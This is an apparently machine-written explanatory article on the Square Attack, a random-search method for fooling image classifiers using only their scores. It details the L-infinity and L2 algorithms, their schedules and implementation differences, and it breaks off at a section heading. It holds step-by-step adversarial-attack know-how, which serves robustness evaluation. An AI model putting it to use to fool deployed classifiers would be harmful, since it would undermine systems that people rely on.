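# The Square Attack: how its random search works, what has been proved about it, and why it changes squares

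## Attacking an image classifier through its scores

The Square Attack is an algorithm for fooling image classifiers. It starts with a picture that a classifier labels correctly and searches for a slightly altered version that the classifier labels wrongly. It uses only the scores, one per class, that the classifier returns for each picture, and needs no knowledge of the classifier's architecture or weights. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced the method in *Square Attack* (2019) and published it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020. At each step, the attack recolours a randomly placed square of the image. It keeps the change if the true class's score falls relative to those of the other classes, and otherwise undoes it. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on.

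Researchers run attacks of this kind mainly to measure how robust a classifier is. The Square Attack soon became part of AutoAttack, a collection of attacks for that purpose. It is less obvious why such a crude method works so well, and the explanation starts with the problem it solves.

### The attack as a minimisation problem

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Researchers compare most of these attacks on photographs from the ImageNet collection, often at a size of 224 by 224 pixels. A colour photograph of that size has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. We call this list $x$ and its length $d$. The classifier $f$ turns $x$ into $K$ scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

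An adversarial example is an image $\hat{x}$ that lies within a set distance of an image $x$ and that the classifier gets wrong, although it classified $x$ correctly. The distance is a substitute for human judgment of whether the two images look the same. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) point out in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* that researchers measure the difference with a norm because they can't rely on human perception in practice. The difference, $\hat{x}-x$, is called the perturbation, and its largest allowed size is the budget, $\epsilon$.

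The Square Attack comes in two versions because the two norms used to measure changes to the image constrain an attacker differently. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. With a budget of 0.05, each of the 150,528 values may change by up to 0.05 (about 13 steps on the scale from 0 to 255), and all of them may do so at once. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so changing one value more leaves less room to change the others. With an L2 budget of 5, the attacker could change every value by about 0.013, or change 25 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

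What the attacker can observe matters as much as the budget. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network and can compute the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss changes with each pixel value. A score-based attacker can only submit images and read the scores, as a user of an image-recognition app might. A decision-based attacker has an even harder task because they see only the winning class. Each submitted image is one query, and researchers compare score-based attacks by how many queries they need.

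To turn scores into something an algorithm can push down, Andriushchenko and colleagues use the margin loss, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score:

$$L(\hat{x})=f_y(\hat{x})-\max\{f_k(\hat{x}) : k\neq y\},$$

where $y$ is the true class. Once the margin loss is negative, some other class has won. Suppose a classifier knows three classes and the picture shows a cat:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss |
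|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| First change | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second change | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third change | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

The first change reduces the margin from 0.7 to 0.4, so it is worth keeping. The second lowers the cat score further but widens the margin, because the dog score drops by even more. After the third, the fox score is higher than both, and the attack has succeeded. Dog was the closest rival for most of the way, but the attack discussed here is untargeted, so any wrong class will do. A targeted attack is harder because it has to reach one particular wrong class.

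The whole task then fits on one line:

$$\min_{\hat{x}\in[0,1]^d} L(\hat{x})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p\le\epsilon,$$

with $p$ equal to 2 or infinity. The condition $\hat{x}\in[0,1]^d$ only ensures that the result is still an image. Many papers maximise a loss where this one minimises, which is the same problem with the sign turned round. Nor does the attacker need the true minimum, which for a neural network would be out of reach anyway. Any point with a negative margin is enough, and the Square Attack stops at the first one it finds.

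### Random search

The Square Attack uses random search, an optimisation method that comes from control engineering and is much older than neural image classifiers. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, proposed tuning systems with many parameters by random trial and described a device that did it. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit random search to an article that Rastrigin published in 1963. The method starts at some point, draws a random change, and evaluates the loss at the changed point. If the loss has fallen, it moves to the changed point; otherwise it stays at the old one. Then it draws again. In the 1963 scheme, the change was a step of fixed length in a uniformly random direction. Later variants differ mostly in the proposal distribution, the rule for drawing the change, and most of the Square Attack's own ideas also concern this rule.

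Researchers in evolutionary computation call this loop a (1+1) evolution strategy, in which one parent produces one offspring and the better of the two survives. Auger and Hansen (2013), in *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions*, describe the textbook form, which dates from the 1960s. It draws candidates from a normal distribution centred on the current solution and adjusts the step size so that a certain share of them succeeds. Roith and colleagues class the Square Attack as a (1+1) evolution strategy. The label fits the keep-or-discard rule well but the rest less so, because the attack uses squares instead of a normal distribution and shrinks its steps on a schedule fixed in advance, whatever the success rate.

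Neither name refers here to blind sampling, which means drawing many perturbations independently and hoping that one works. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, use "random search" for something closer to that method. They contrast it with the (1+1) strategy, which moves its centre to the best candidate so far. Andriushchenko and colleagues rule out that meaning of "random search" in a footnote.

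The gap between the two is large, as a toy calculation illustrates. Suppose the loss were linear, with an equally steep slope in each of the 150,528 values, and count the gain from moving one value by $\epsilon$ in the helpful direction as one unit. The best possible perturbation gains 150,528 units. If the attacker moves every value up or down at random, the helpful and harmful moves nearly cancel, and the typical result is a gain or loss of about 388 units, the square root of 150,528. The best of 10,000 such draws would gain perhaps 1,500 units. Suppose instead that the attacker starts from one of these random perturbations, reverses one randomly chosen value per query, and keeps the reversal only if the loss falls. After 10,000 queries, the gains add up to nearly 10,000 units. Real networks are not linear, and reversing one value at a time is a poor proposal, but building on changes that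 have already worked is still an advantage.

### Finite differences, corners and tiles

By 2019 there were three ideas about score-based attacks for the Square Attack to draw on. The oldest is to recover the gradient from the scores. Raise one value by a small amount $\delta$, and the change in the loss divided by $\delta$ approximates the slope for that value:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+\delta e_i)-L(x)}{\delta},$$

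where $e_i$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This is the method of finite differences, and its trouble is the bill. One gradient of a 224-pixel image costs 150,529 queries, and a gradient attack may take many steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used a two-sided version with two queries per value and counted 536,406 for one gradient of Inception v3, a network with larger input images. At ten milliseconds a query, that is an hour and a half for a single step. Their way round it was to update a few values at a time. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) turned to natural evolution strategies, which probe in random directions that move all the values at once and average those directions, weighted by the loss. Such an estimate is rough, but rough can be enough. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, gave a randomly chosen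 fifth of the values the correct gradient sign and the rest a random one, and a single step of size 0.05 then fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

The second idea removes the need for a gradient. An L-infinity budget confines the perturbation to a box. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) argued that the best perturbations are at the corners of this box, where every value has moved by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. They replaced the loss near $x$ with its linear approximation, which has an optimum at a corner because the attacker can push each value separately as far as it will go in whichever direction helps. This doesn't prove the same for a curved loss, so they also ran projected gradient descent, a strong white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back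 into the box after each one. When it had converged on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, most of the values were at $\pm\epsilon$, and the results on ImageNet were similar. This evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because the L-infinity form of the attack moves every value by the sign of its gradient and so tends to drive values to the edge of the box. The success of an attack restricted to corners is more persuasive. Moon and colleagues searched only over which values get a plus and which a minus, adding values to the plus set and removing them as long as that helped. This search has no learning rate to tune, and in some settings it matched the success rate of the white-box attack.

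A third way to reduce the work is to use the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients of neighbouring pixels tend to be similar too. They replaced each square tile of the true gradient with the tile's average and measured how closely the result still pointed in the original direction. Over 5,000 ImageNet images, the agreement stayed fairly high even for large tiles. An attacker can therefore look for one number per tile and colour channel, which reduces 150,528 unknowns to 2,352 when tiles are 8 pixels wide. Moon and colleagues used the same regularity by starting with coarse blocks and splitting each into four as the search went on. Meunier and colleagues used evolution strategies to choose the tile values, and found that at the right tile size, a single random draw of tiled noise could fool standard ImageNet networks without any search. The toy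 calculation helps explain this. If the slopes agreed perfectly within each 8-pixel tile, random tiled noise would typically shift the loss by about 3,100 units, eight times as much as noise drawn separately for every value. Real gradients agree only partly, so the true factor is presumably smaller.

### What the Square Attack kept and what it changed

The Square Attack took little from the finite-difference attacks beyond their setting, in which the attacker sees the classifier's scores and counts queries. It follows Moon and colleagues in estimating no gradient and in using the corners of the L-infinity ball. In the L-infinity version, every value stays at $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from the original throughout the search, except where that would take it outside the range from 0 to 1. An L2 ball has no corners, so the L2 version keeps the perturbation at the full budget by other means.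 The squares that the attack changes derive from the tiles used in earlier attacks.

The Square Attack differs from earlier attacks mainly in that it draws a new position, anywhere in the image, for each proposed square. Earlier attacks changed only the cells of a grid. Moon and colleagues refined the grid as the attack ran, while Ilyas and colleagues and Meunier and colleagues fixed the size and position of the tiles at the outset. In a 224-pixel image, an 8-pixel square can take 47,089 positions, compared with 784 on a grid of 8-pixel tiles. Later squares can also partly cover earlier ones, so the resulting patches of colour need not be square. Andriushchenko and colleagues say this freedom makes their attack more flexible and more effective than the grid-based ones.

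Random search does without the gradient, but it wastes information. It uses each query only to learn whether the loss fell, ignoring by how much. It also keeps no record of rejected squares, so it may soon try nearly the same one again. Even so, the Square Attack mostly needed fewer queries than competing attacks in the 2019 tests.

Using only scores also protects the attack against gradient masking, which was much of the motivation for it. Gradient masking occurs when the loss around an image is flat, jagged or random, so the classifier's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the classifier looks robust when it is not.

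*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) described gradient masking and got past it by attacking a substitute model with usable gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Finite-difference attacks can fail in the same way, because they estimate the gradient that the defence has made unreliable. The Square Attack compares the scores of two images that differ by a whole square, inside which values jump by as much as $2\epsilon$, so the shape of the loss at very small scales affects it much less. This makes it a useful check on white-box results, because Athalye and colleagues list an attack without gradients doing better than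 one with them among the symptoms of masking.

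## The L-infinity attack: stripes, squares and a shrinking side length

The L-infinity version of the Square Attack takes an image $x$ of $w \times w$ pixels, its correct class, a budget $\epsilon$ and a limit on the number of queries.

1. For every column of pixels, draw a random sign in each colour channel. Raise that channel by $\epsilon$ all the way down the column if the sign is plus, and lower it by $\epsilon$ if the sign is minus. Cut off anything below 0 or above 1. This striped image is the first $\hat{x}$. Submit it and record its margin loss.
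2. Stop if the margin loss is negative or the queries have run out.
3. Look up the side length $h$ for the current iteration.
4. Draw a position for an $h$ by $h$ square, with every position that fits inside the image equally likely.
5. Draw one random sign per colour channel. Add $2\epsilon$ to that channel throughout the square if the sign is plus, and subtract $2\epsilon$ if it is minus.
6. Clip the result, first to within $\epsilon$ of the original image and then to the range from 0 to 1.
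7. Submit the clipped image. If its margin loss is lower than the recorded one, it becomes the new $\hat{x}$ and its loss becomes the new record. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 2.

Between iterations, the attack stores only the current image, its loss and the number of queries so far. It rejects any proposal that does not improve the loss, including one that leaves it unchanged. For some images the stripes alone are enough, and the attack ends after one query.

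### Why adding 2ε amounts to painting

A shift of $2\epsilon$ looks too large, since the budget allows a change of only $\epsilon$. But after step 1, nearly every value is already at one end of its allowed range, at $x_i+\epsilon$ or $x_i-\epsilon$, and the two ends are $2\epsilon$ apart. A smaller shift could not take a value from one end to the other. There are four cases:

| Current value | Shift | After the shift | After clipping |
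|---|---|---|---|
| $x_i+\epsilon$ | $+2\epsilon$ | $x_i+3\epsilon$ | $x_i+\epsilon$ |
| $x_i-\epsilon$ | $+2\epsilon$ | $x_i+\epsilon$ | $x_i+\epsilon$ |
| $x_i+\epsilon$ | $-2\epsilon$ | $x_i-\epsilon$ | $x_i-\epsilon$ |
| $x_i-\epsilon$ | $-2\epsilon$ | $x_i-3\epsilon$ | $x_i-\epsilon$ |

The last column depends only on the sign of the shift. Steps 5 and 6 together therefore overwrite any earlier changes inside the square with the original image plus $\epsilon$ or minus $\epsilon$.

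Overwriting also works for values near 0 or 1, but one end of the range is closer to the original value. If the original value is 0.02 and the budget is 0.05, the lower end would be −0.03, which is not a legal pixel value, so the attack uses 0 instead. Adding 0.1 to that 0 gives 0.1, which clipping reduces to 0.07, the usual upper end. In a completely black area, the lower end is the original value. This matters for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, because a minus sign restores most of the pixels it touches to their original values.

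With three colour channels there are $2^3=8$ combinations of signs. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) describes the attack as a uniform choice among eight colours. A plus in all three channels makes the square lighter, and a plus in red with a minus in green and blue makes it redder. The picture stays visible because the attack shifts the original values instead of replacing them.

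Some queries are therefore useless. If a square already has a single colour throughout, one draw in eight picks that colour again and changes nothing. This is rare at the start, when a square 50 pixels wide covers 50 random stripes, but it becomes more common once small squares land inside larger ones that the attack has accepted. The code that Andriushchenko and colleagues released avoids these queries by redrawing the colour until the square would change. It also writes plus or minus $\epsilon$ directly into the square. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, instead adds $2\epsilon$ and clips, as in the list above, and doesn't check whether the square would change. For colour images, the check saves at most one query in eight. For MNIST, which has one channel and so only two "colours", it can save up to half.

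### A small example

Take a grey image of 6 by 6 pixels, with a budget of 0.1 and squares of side 2. Only the signs matter for following the search, so the grids below show plus where the current value is at the upper end of its range and minus where it is at the lower end. The stripes come first, with a margin loss of, say, 0.70:

```
start            first proposal    second proposal
margin 0.70      margin 0.62       margin 0.66

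+ - - + - +      + - - + - +       + - - + - +
+ - - + - +      + + + + - +       + + + + - +
+ - - + - +      + + + + - +       + + - - - +
+ - - + - +      + - - + - +       + - - - - +
+ - - + - +      + - - + - +       + - - + - +
+ - - + - +      + - - + - +       + - - + - +
```

The first proposal puts a plus square on rows 2 and 3, columns 2 and 3. All four pixels were at the lower end. With some original values chosen to include a very light and a very dark pixel, the arithmetic is as follows:

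| Pixel (row, column) | Original | Current | After adding 0.2 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2, 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3, 2 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3, 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The margin falls from 0.70 to 0.62, so the attack keeps the square. The next proposal is a minus square on rows 3 and 4, columns 3 and 4. It overlaps the first square in one pixel, the dark one, which changes from 0.14 back to 0. Two more pixels go from plus to minus, and the fourth was already at minus. The margin rises to 0.66. The attack compares this with the current margin of 0.62, not the starting margin of 0.70, so it discards the proposal and restores the previous pixel values.

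Suppose the third proposal is a square on rows 2 and 3, columns 3 and 4, where all four pixels are already at plus. Choosing plus would waste the query, because only minus would change the image.

In this small example, the accepted square joined the plus stripes on both sides of it, forming a shape four pixels wide that no single proposal could have produced. The attack rejected the second square as a whole, though some of its pixels may well have been improvements. It can separate the good pixels from the bad ones only by trying a different square later.

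### Where the squares fall

The attack chooses each square's position uniformly at random, so pixels near the centre fall inside more proposed squares, on average, than pixels near the edge. A square 50 pixels wide has 175 × 175 = 30,625 possible positions in an image 224 pixels wide. A pixel near the centre is inside the square in 2,500 of them, and a corner pixel in one. The imbalance shrinks with the squares, to nine to one when they are 3 pixels wide. Over 10,000 iterations with the ImageNet settings, a central pixel falls inside about 20 proposed squares and a corner pixel inside 0.2 on average, so the corner pixel usually keeps the colour of its first stripe. Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so this bias may do no harm and could even help.

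The released code also never places a square over the last row or column, because its largest random offset is one too small. Torchattacks has the same error. The pixels there keep their stripes until the end of the attack. They make up 0.9% of an image 224 pixels wide, which hardly matters, but about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 pixels wide.

### The schedule for the side length

The user sets one number, $p$, which is the share of the image's pixels that the first squares cover. (It has nothing to do with the $p$ that distinguishes the norms.) The side length is the whole number nearest to

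$$\sqrt{p\,w^2}=w\sqrt{p}.$$

The attack then halves $p$ at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of a run of 10,000. Halving the area divides the side by about 1.41, so the squares shrink more gently than the halvings suggest. With $p$ equal to 0.05 and an image 224 pixels wide, $p\,w^2$ starts at 2,508.8, whose square root is 50.09, and the first squares are 50 pixels wide. The last column of the table gives the sides that Torchattacks uses for the same starting value and the same number of queries:

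| Iterations | Side in the paper | Share of the image | Side in Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50 | 5.0% | 50 |
| 11–50 | 35 | 2.4% | 35 |
| 51–200 | 25 | 1.2% | 25 |
| 201–500 | 18 | 0.65% | 18 |
| 501–1,000 | 18 | 0.65% | 13 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 13 | 0.34% | 9 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 9 | 0.16% | 6 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 6 | 0.07% | 4 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 4 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 8,001–10,000 | 3 | 0.02% | 2 |

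The two columns differ from iteration 500 onward because Torchattacks, whose version builds on the AutoAttack code, adds a halving there that the paper does not list, making nine in total. Its schedule then stays one halving ahead, and its squares end at 2 pixels instead of 3. Anyone comparing results between programs should check which list each one uses.

Most of the repainting happens early. Of the roughly 20 squares that cover a central pixel, about ten come from the first 1,000 iterations. The final 2,000 iterations use squares of 9 pixels and touch only about 30% of the image, so the attack doesn't come close to checking the whole image at the finest scale, even when it uses every query.

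Andriushchenko and colleagues compare the shrinking squares to the decreasing step size in gradient-based optimisation. A toy calculation shows why large squares should come first. In it, a one-channel image is divided into patches, and each patch has a right sign and a wrong one, independently of its neighbours. Turning a wrong patch right lowers the loss by one unit, and turning a right patch wrong raises it by one. At the start, about half the patches are right by chance. A square that covers 25 patches then lowers the loss in 44% of proposals, and the average reduction per query is 1.4 units, counting rejected proposals as zero. A square that covers a single patch lowers the loss in 25% of proposals, with an average reduction of 0.25 units per query.

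Once three quarters of the patches are right, a 25-patch square usually spoils far more patches than it corrects. It succeeds about 2% of the time and gains roughly 0.04 units on average, while a single-patch square still succeeds 12.5% of the time and gains 0.125. Large squares started out more than five times as productive as single patches and are now about a third as productive. In a real image, the best sign tends to be the same for neighbouring pixels, so large squares should stay useful for longer than in this calculation, but the best size would still fall as successful changes fill the image.

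None of this determines when to halve $p$, and the attack follows a fixed schedule even if the current size is still working well. Yatsura and colleagues object that choosing the schedule takes considerable manual design. They trained a small neural network to pick the size from the number of queries so far and the recent success rate, which brings the attack closer to the classical (1+1) evolution strategy. The network did better than the fixed schedules they tested. The original attack does use the same eight halving points for every data set, though, and only the initial value of $p$ changes.

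### Values of p, and two ways to spend 5,000 queries

These are the published starting values, with the first and last side lengths that follow from them:

| Images | Width | $p$ | First side | Last side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | 224 | 0.05 | 50 | 3 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 224 | 0.01 | 22 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0.3 | 18 | 1 |
| MNIST, according to the main text | 28 | 0.8 | 25 | 2 |
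| MNIST, according to the supplement | 28 | 0.3 | 15 | 1 |

The two values for MNIST contradict each other. The first squares would cover about 80% of the image under one value and about 30% under the other, although both runs end with tiny squares.

The attack uses larger values of $p$ for smaller images. The first squares are smaller in pixels than on ImageNet, but they cover more of the image. The targeted attack instead starts with smaller squares, which cover only 1% of the image. Perhaps this is because pushing the classifier toward one particular class takes a more detailed pattern than pushing it away from one, so very large squares stop helping sooner.

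The halving points scale with the query limit. Yatsura and colleagues give them as 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the total. A run with a limit of 1,000 queries therefore halves $p$ at iterations 1, 5, 20, 100 and so on, and its squares are 3 pixels wide by the end. At iteration 1,000, a run with a limit of 10,000 has only just finished with 18-pixel squares. So stopping a longer run after 1,000 queries doesn't show how the attack performs with a limit of 1,000. An attacker who doesn't know in advance how many queries they will get has to guess, and guessing too high or too low makes the attack less effective.

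AutoAttack breaks this rule. According to Yatsura and colleagues, its version starts at $p=0.8$ and makes 5,000 queries, but it halves $p$ on the schedule for 10,000. On a 224-pixel image, the first squares are 200 pixels wide. Only six of the eight published halving points come before query 5,000, so the squares never get narrower than 25 pixels, or 18 with the extra halving at query 500, which is too wide for fine detail.

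Torchattacks also defaults to $p=0.8$ and 5,000 queries, but it does rescale the schedule. Its nine halvings bring the squares down to 9 pixels by the end. Two programs that run the Square Attack with the same $p$ and number of queries can therefore spend most of those queries on squares of quite different sizes, so a paper that reports only those two settings hasn't fully specified the attack.

The released code also draws a separate square for each image, while Torchattacks draws one square per iteration and applies it to every image in the batch on which the attack has not yet succeeded. This doesn't change the chance of success for any single image, but it correlates the results within a batch, so the batch average should vary more from one random seed to the next.

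### Why the search starts from stripes

The case analysis above requires every value to start at an end of its range. Any pattern of signs satisfies this, including independent noise in every pixel or a single flat colour. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose vertical stripes one pixel wide because Yin and colleagues had reported in 2019 that image classifiers are particularly sensitive to some high-frequency patterns, which change quickly from one pixel to the next.

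A stripe pattern has 224 columns and three channels, so it takes 672 random signs, against 150,528 for independent noise. Its colour changes at random from column to column but stays constant down each column. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a horizontal and a vertical frequency. Because stripes don't vary vertically, all their waves have a vertical frequency of zero, which leaves 224 of the 50,176 possible frequencies in a 224-by-224 image. Independent noise of the same size has the same total energy but spreads it over all the frequencies, so stripes put 224 times as much energy, on average, into each frequency they use. If the classifier is sensitive to some of those frequencies, stripes will disturb it much more than noise.

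That is a fairly loose reason to try stripes. Random stripes contain slow horizontal waves as well as fast ones, and the argument gives no reason to prefer vertical stripes to horizontal ones. The direction seems to have been chosen by trial and error, since a comment in the released code notes only that vertical stripes work best for untargeted attacks, though the code also uses them for targeted ones. Yatsura and colleagues set out to replace the attack's hand-made choices with learned ones, but they kept the stripes unchanged and learned only the sizes and colours of the squares.

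The stripes also stay in the image for a long time, because the search removes them only where it accepts a square. The typical adversarial example from this attack is therefore a patchwork of coloured rectangles with striped areas in between. Measuring how much the stripes contribute to the attack's success requires experiments that replace them with something else.

### A different loss for targeted attacks

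For a targeted attack, with target class $t$, the margin loss has an obvious counterpart, the highest score among the other classes minus the score of $t$, which turns negative exactly when the attack succeeds. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss instead:

$$L(\hat{x})=-f_t(\hat{x})+\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(\hat{x})}.$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to class $t$. The search depends only on whether each square lowers the loss, so an attack that maximised the probability of $t$ itself would accept and reject exactly the same squares. With only two classes, using the margin instead of cross-entropy would also lead to the same decisions, since each would be an increasing function of the other. The choice between them matters when there are more classes, as in ImageNet, which has 1,000.

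Suppose two classes are far ahead of the target, and a proposal nearly eliminates one of them:

| | Leading class | Second class | Target | Targeted margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 10.00 | 9.90 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 8.64 |
| Proposal | 10.05 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 8.05 | 8.17 |

The target has to overtake both classes, so this proposal is progress. Of the two, the margin loss includes only the leading class, which has gained slightly, so an attack based on the margin would reject the square. The attack uses cross-entropy instead, which falls by almost half a unit, so it keeps the square.

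In the untargeted problem, by contrast, the attacker has to push down one class, and only one of the other 999 needs to overtake it. Under cross-entropy, a square would count as an improvement if it slightly raised hundreds of classes that are far from overtaking the true class, because this also lowers the true class's probability. The margin compares the true class only with its strongest rival, so such changes don't affect it.

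Cross-entropy has a small drawback in the targeted case, because the loss can rise on the same step that makes the attack succeed. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.30 and the leading class 0.45. If a square lowers the target to 0.28 and leaves every other class at 0.27 or less, the classifier chooses the target. But the loss has risen because the target's probability fell, so the released code would discard the successful image. Torchattacks avoids this by accepting any image that achieves the attacker's goal, whatever its loss. However, it uses the margin loss by default even for targeted attacks, so a user who wants the published targeted attack has to select cross-entropy by hand.

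## The L2 attack: moving perturbation from one window to another

In the L-infinity attack, repainting one square doesn't limit how much the rest of the image can change. Under an L2 budget, the squares of all the changes can add up to at most $\epsilon^2$, which is 25 when the budget is 5. Changing one value by 0.3 uses 0.09 of that 25, as much as about 540 changes of 0.013, which is the size of each change when the budget is spread evenly over a 224×224 image. Once the perturbation uses the whole budget, the attacker can enlarge it in one place only by shrinking it in another.

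Successful L2 perturbations tend to be localised, with large changes to some pixels and very small ones to many others. The L-infinity recipe can't produce this pattern under an L2 limit. The attacker would set every value to $+\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ or $-\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ and then reverse signs square by square, which keeps the norm at $\epsilon$ but also keeps every change at 0.013, about three steps on the scale from 0 to 255. SignHunter, a rival attack that searches over patterns of signs, restricts itself to such points in its L2 version, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute its failure on some MNIST networks to this restriction. The L2 version of the Square Attack therefore uses a peaked pattern instead of a flat square, and takes the perturbation for each new peak from elsewhere in the image.

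### A pattern with two peaks

The building block is a rectangle of $h_1$ rows and $h_2$ columns, with $h_1\ge h_2$, whose values are highest at the centre. Let $n=\lfloor h_1/2\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. Let $t$ be the distance from the pixel in row $r$ and column $s$ to the centre, counting a diagonal step as one:

$$t=\max\left\{\left|r-\lfloor h_1/2\rfloor-1\right|,\ \left|s-\lfloor h_2/2\rfloor-1\right|\right\}.$$

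The value at that pixel is

$$\eta^{(h_1,h_2)}_{r,s}=\sum_{k=0}^{n-t}\frac{1}{(n+1-k)^2}.$$

The sum amounts to stacking square slabs on top of each other. The smallest slab covers only the centre pixel and has height 1. The next is 3 pixels wide and has height 1/4, the one after that is 5 pixels wide and has height 1/9, and so on. For a 5 by 5 square, $n=2$ and there are three possible values:

- centre: $1/9+1/4+1=1.361$
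- inner ring: $1/9+1/4=0.361$
- outer ring: $1/9=0.111$

Larger squares have almost the same peak, since the sum cannot exceed $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.645), but their values fall much lower toward the edge. In a square 71 pixels wide, the centre is about 2,100 times as high as the edge, though no pixel in the square is exactly zero.

The attack doesn't use this single-peaked square as it stands. It puts two rectangles side by side, the first $\lfloor h/2\rfloor$ columns wide and the second taking up the remaining columns, and gives the second a minus sign. Half the time it transposes the result, so that one rectangle sits above the other. With $h=5$, the two versions look like this:

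```
single centre                    two halves of opposite sign

0.111 0.111 0.111 0.111 0.111    0.111 0.111 | -0.111 -0.111 -0.111
0.111 0.361 0.361 0.361 0.111    0.361 0.361 | -0.361 -0.361 -0.361
0.111 0.361 1.361 0.361 0.111    0.361 1.361 | -0.361 -1.361 -0.361
0.111 0.361 0.361 0.361 0.111    0.361 0.361 | -0.361 -0.361 -0.361
0.111 0.111 0.111 0.111 0.111    0.111 0.111 | -0.111 -0.111 -0.111
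```

The two peaks are 2 of the 25 pixels but account for 67% of the pattern's squared norm. Each colour channel gets the whole pattern with its own random sign, so the two halves shift the image towards opposite colours. If the left half becomes redder, the right half becomes more cyan. Andriushchenko and colleagues say this contrast makes the attack more efficient, although in their tests a single peak was only slightly worse.

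### One proposal, step by step

The L2 attack uses the same loop as the L-infinity attack but builds each proposal differently. Algorithm 3 in the original paper gives the procedure. Let $\nu=\hat{x}-x$ be the current perturbation and $c$ the number of colour channels.

1. Draw two windows, $W_1$ and $W_2$, each $h$ by $h$ pixels. Choose their positions independently and uniformly.
2. Compute how much of the squared budget is unused, $\epsilon_{\text{unused}}^2=\epsilon^2-\|\nu\|_2^2$.
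3. Divide the pattern $\eta$ by its norm. The result, $\eta^*$, has norm 1.
4. In each channel $i$, draw a random sign $\rho$ and add the signed pattern to the old content of $W_1$, also scaled to norm 1:

$$\nu_{\text{temp}}=\rho\,\eta^*+\frac{\nu_{W_1,i}}{\|\nu_{W_1,i}\|_2}.$$

5. Work out the norm available to that channel. It combines everything now in the two windows with an equal share of the unused budget:

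$$\epsilon^i_{\text{avail}}=\sqrt{\|\nu_{W_1\cup W_2,i}\|_2^2+\epsilon_{\text{unused}}^2/c}.$$

6. Set the perturbation in $W_2$ to zero. Then fill $W_1$ with $\nu_{\text{temp}}$, scaled to norm $\epsilon^i_{\text{avail}}$.

The attack then clips the image to the range from 0 to 1, submits it, and keeps it if the loss has fallen. Yatsura and colleagues summarize the procedure as two steps, taking the mass (squared norm) from $W_2$ and updating $W_1$.

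Suppose that in one channel the two windows together hold a squared norm of 0.4, of which 0.25 is in $W_1$ and 0.15 in $W_2$, with no overlap. Clipping has left 0.3 of the squared budget unused, so each of the three channels gets 0.1. The channel's account looks like this:

| | Squared norm before | Squared norm after |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $W_2$ | 0.15 | 0 |
| Channel's share of the unused budget | 0.10 | 0 |
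| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The available norm is $\sqrt{0.5}=0.707$. Suppose also that the new pattern is orthogonal to the old content of $W_1$, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. Then $\nu_{\text{temp}}$ is the sum of two orthogonal vectors of norm 1 and has norm 1.414. Scaling it to 0.707 halves both parts. This leaves the old content unchanged, since its norm was already 0.5, and adds the new pattern with a norm of 0.5. With the 5 by 5 pattern above, each peak would change its pixel by about 0.29. The new pattern's squared norm of 0.25 comes from the 0.15 taken from $W_2$ and the 0.1 left over from clipping.

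The numbers usually aren't this neat. Step 4 gives the old content and the new pattern equal weight, however strong the old content was. If $W_1$ had held 0.39 of the 0.4, its old content would have shrunk by a fifth. If it had held only 0.0001, its old content would have grown fifty times stronger. This attack mixes old and new content in fixed proportion, whereas the L-infinity attack erases whatever a new square covers.

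Each query also tests two changes at once. Inside $W_2$, apart from any overlap with $W_1$, the image returns to the original photograph, so the loss falls only if the change in $W_1$ helps the attack more than emptying $W_2$ hurts it. A good pattern can therefore be rejected because $W_2$ covered a useful part of the perturbation. Emptying an area where the perturbation had little effect changes the loss only slightly, so over many queries the budget should move towards the parts of the image where it matters most.

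### Why the norm comes out at exactly ε

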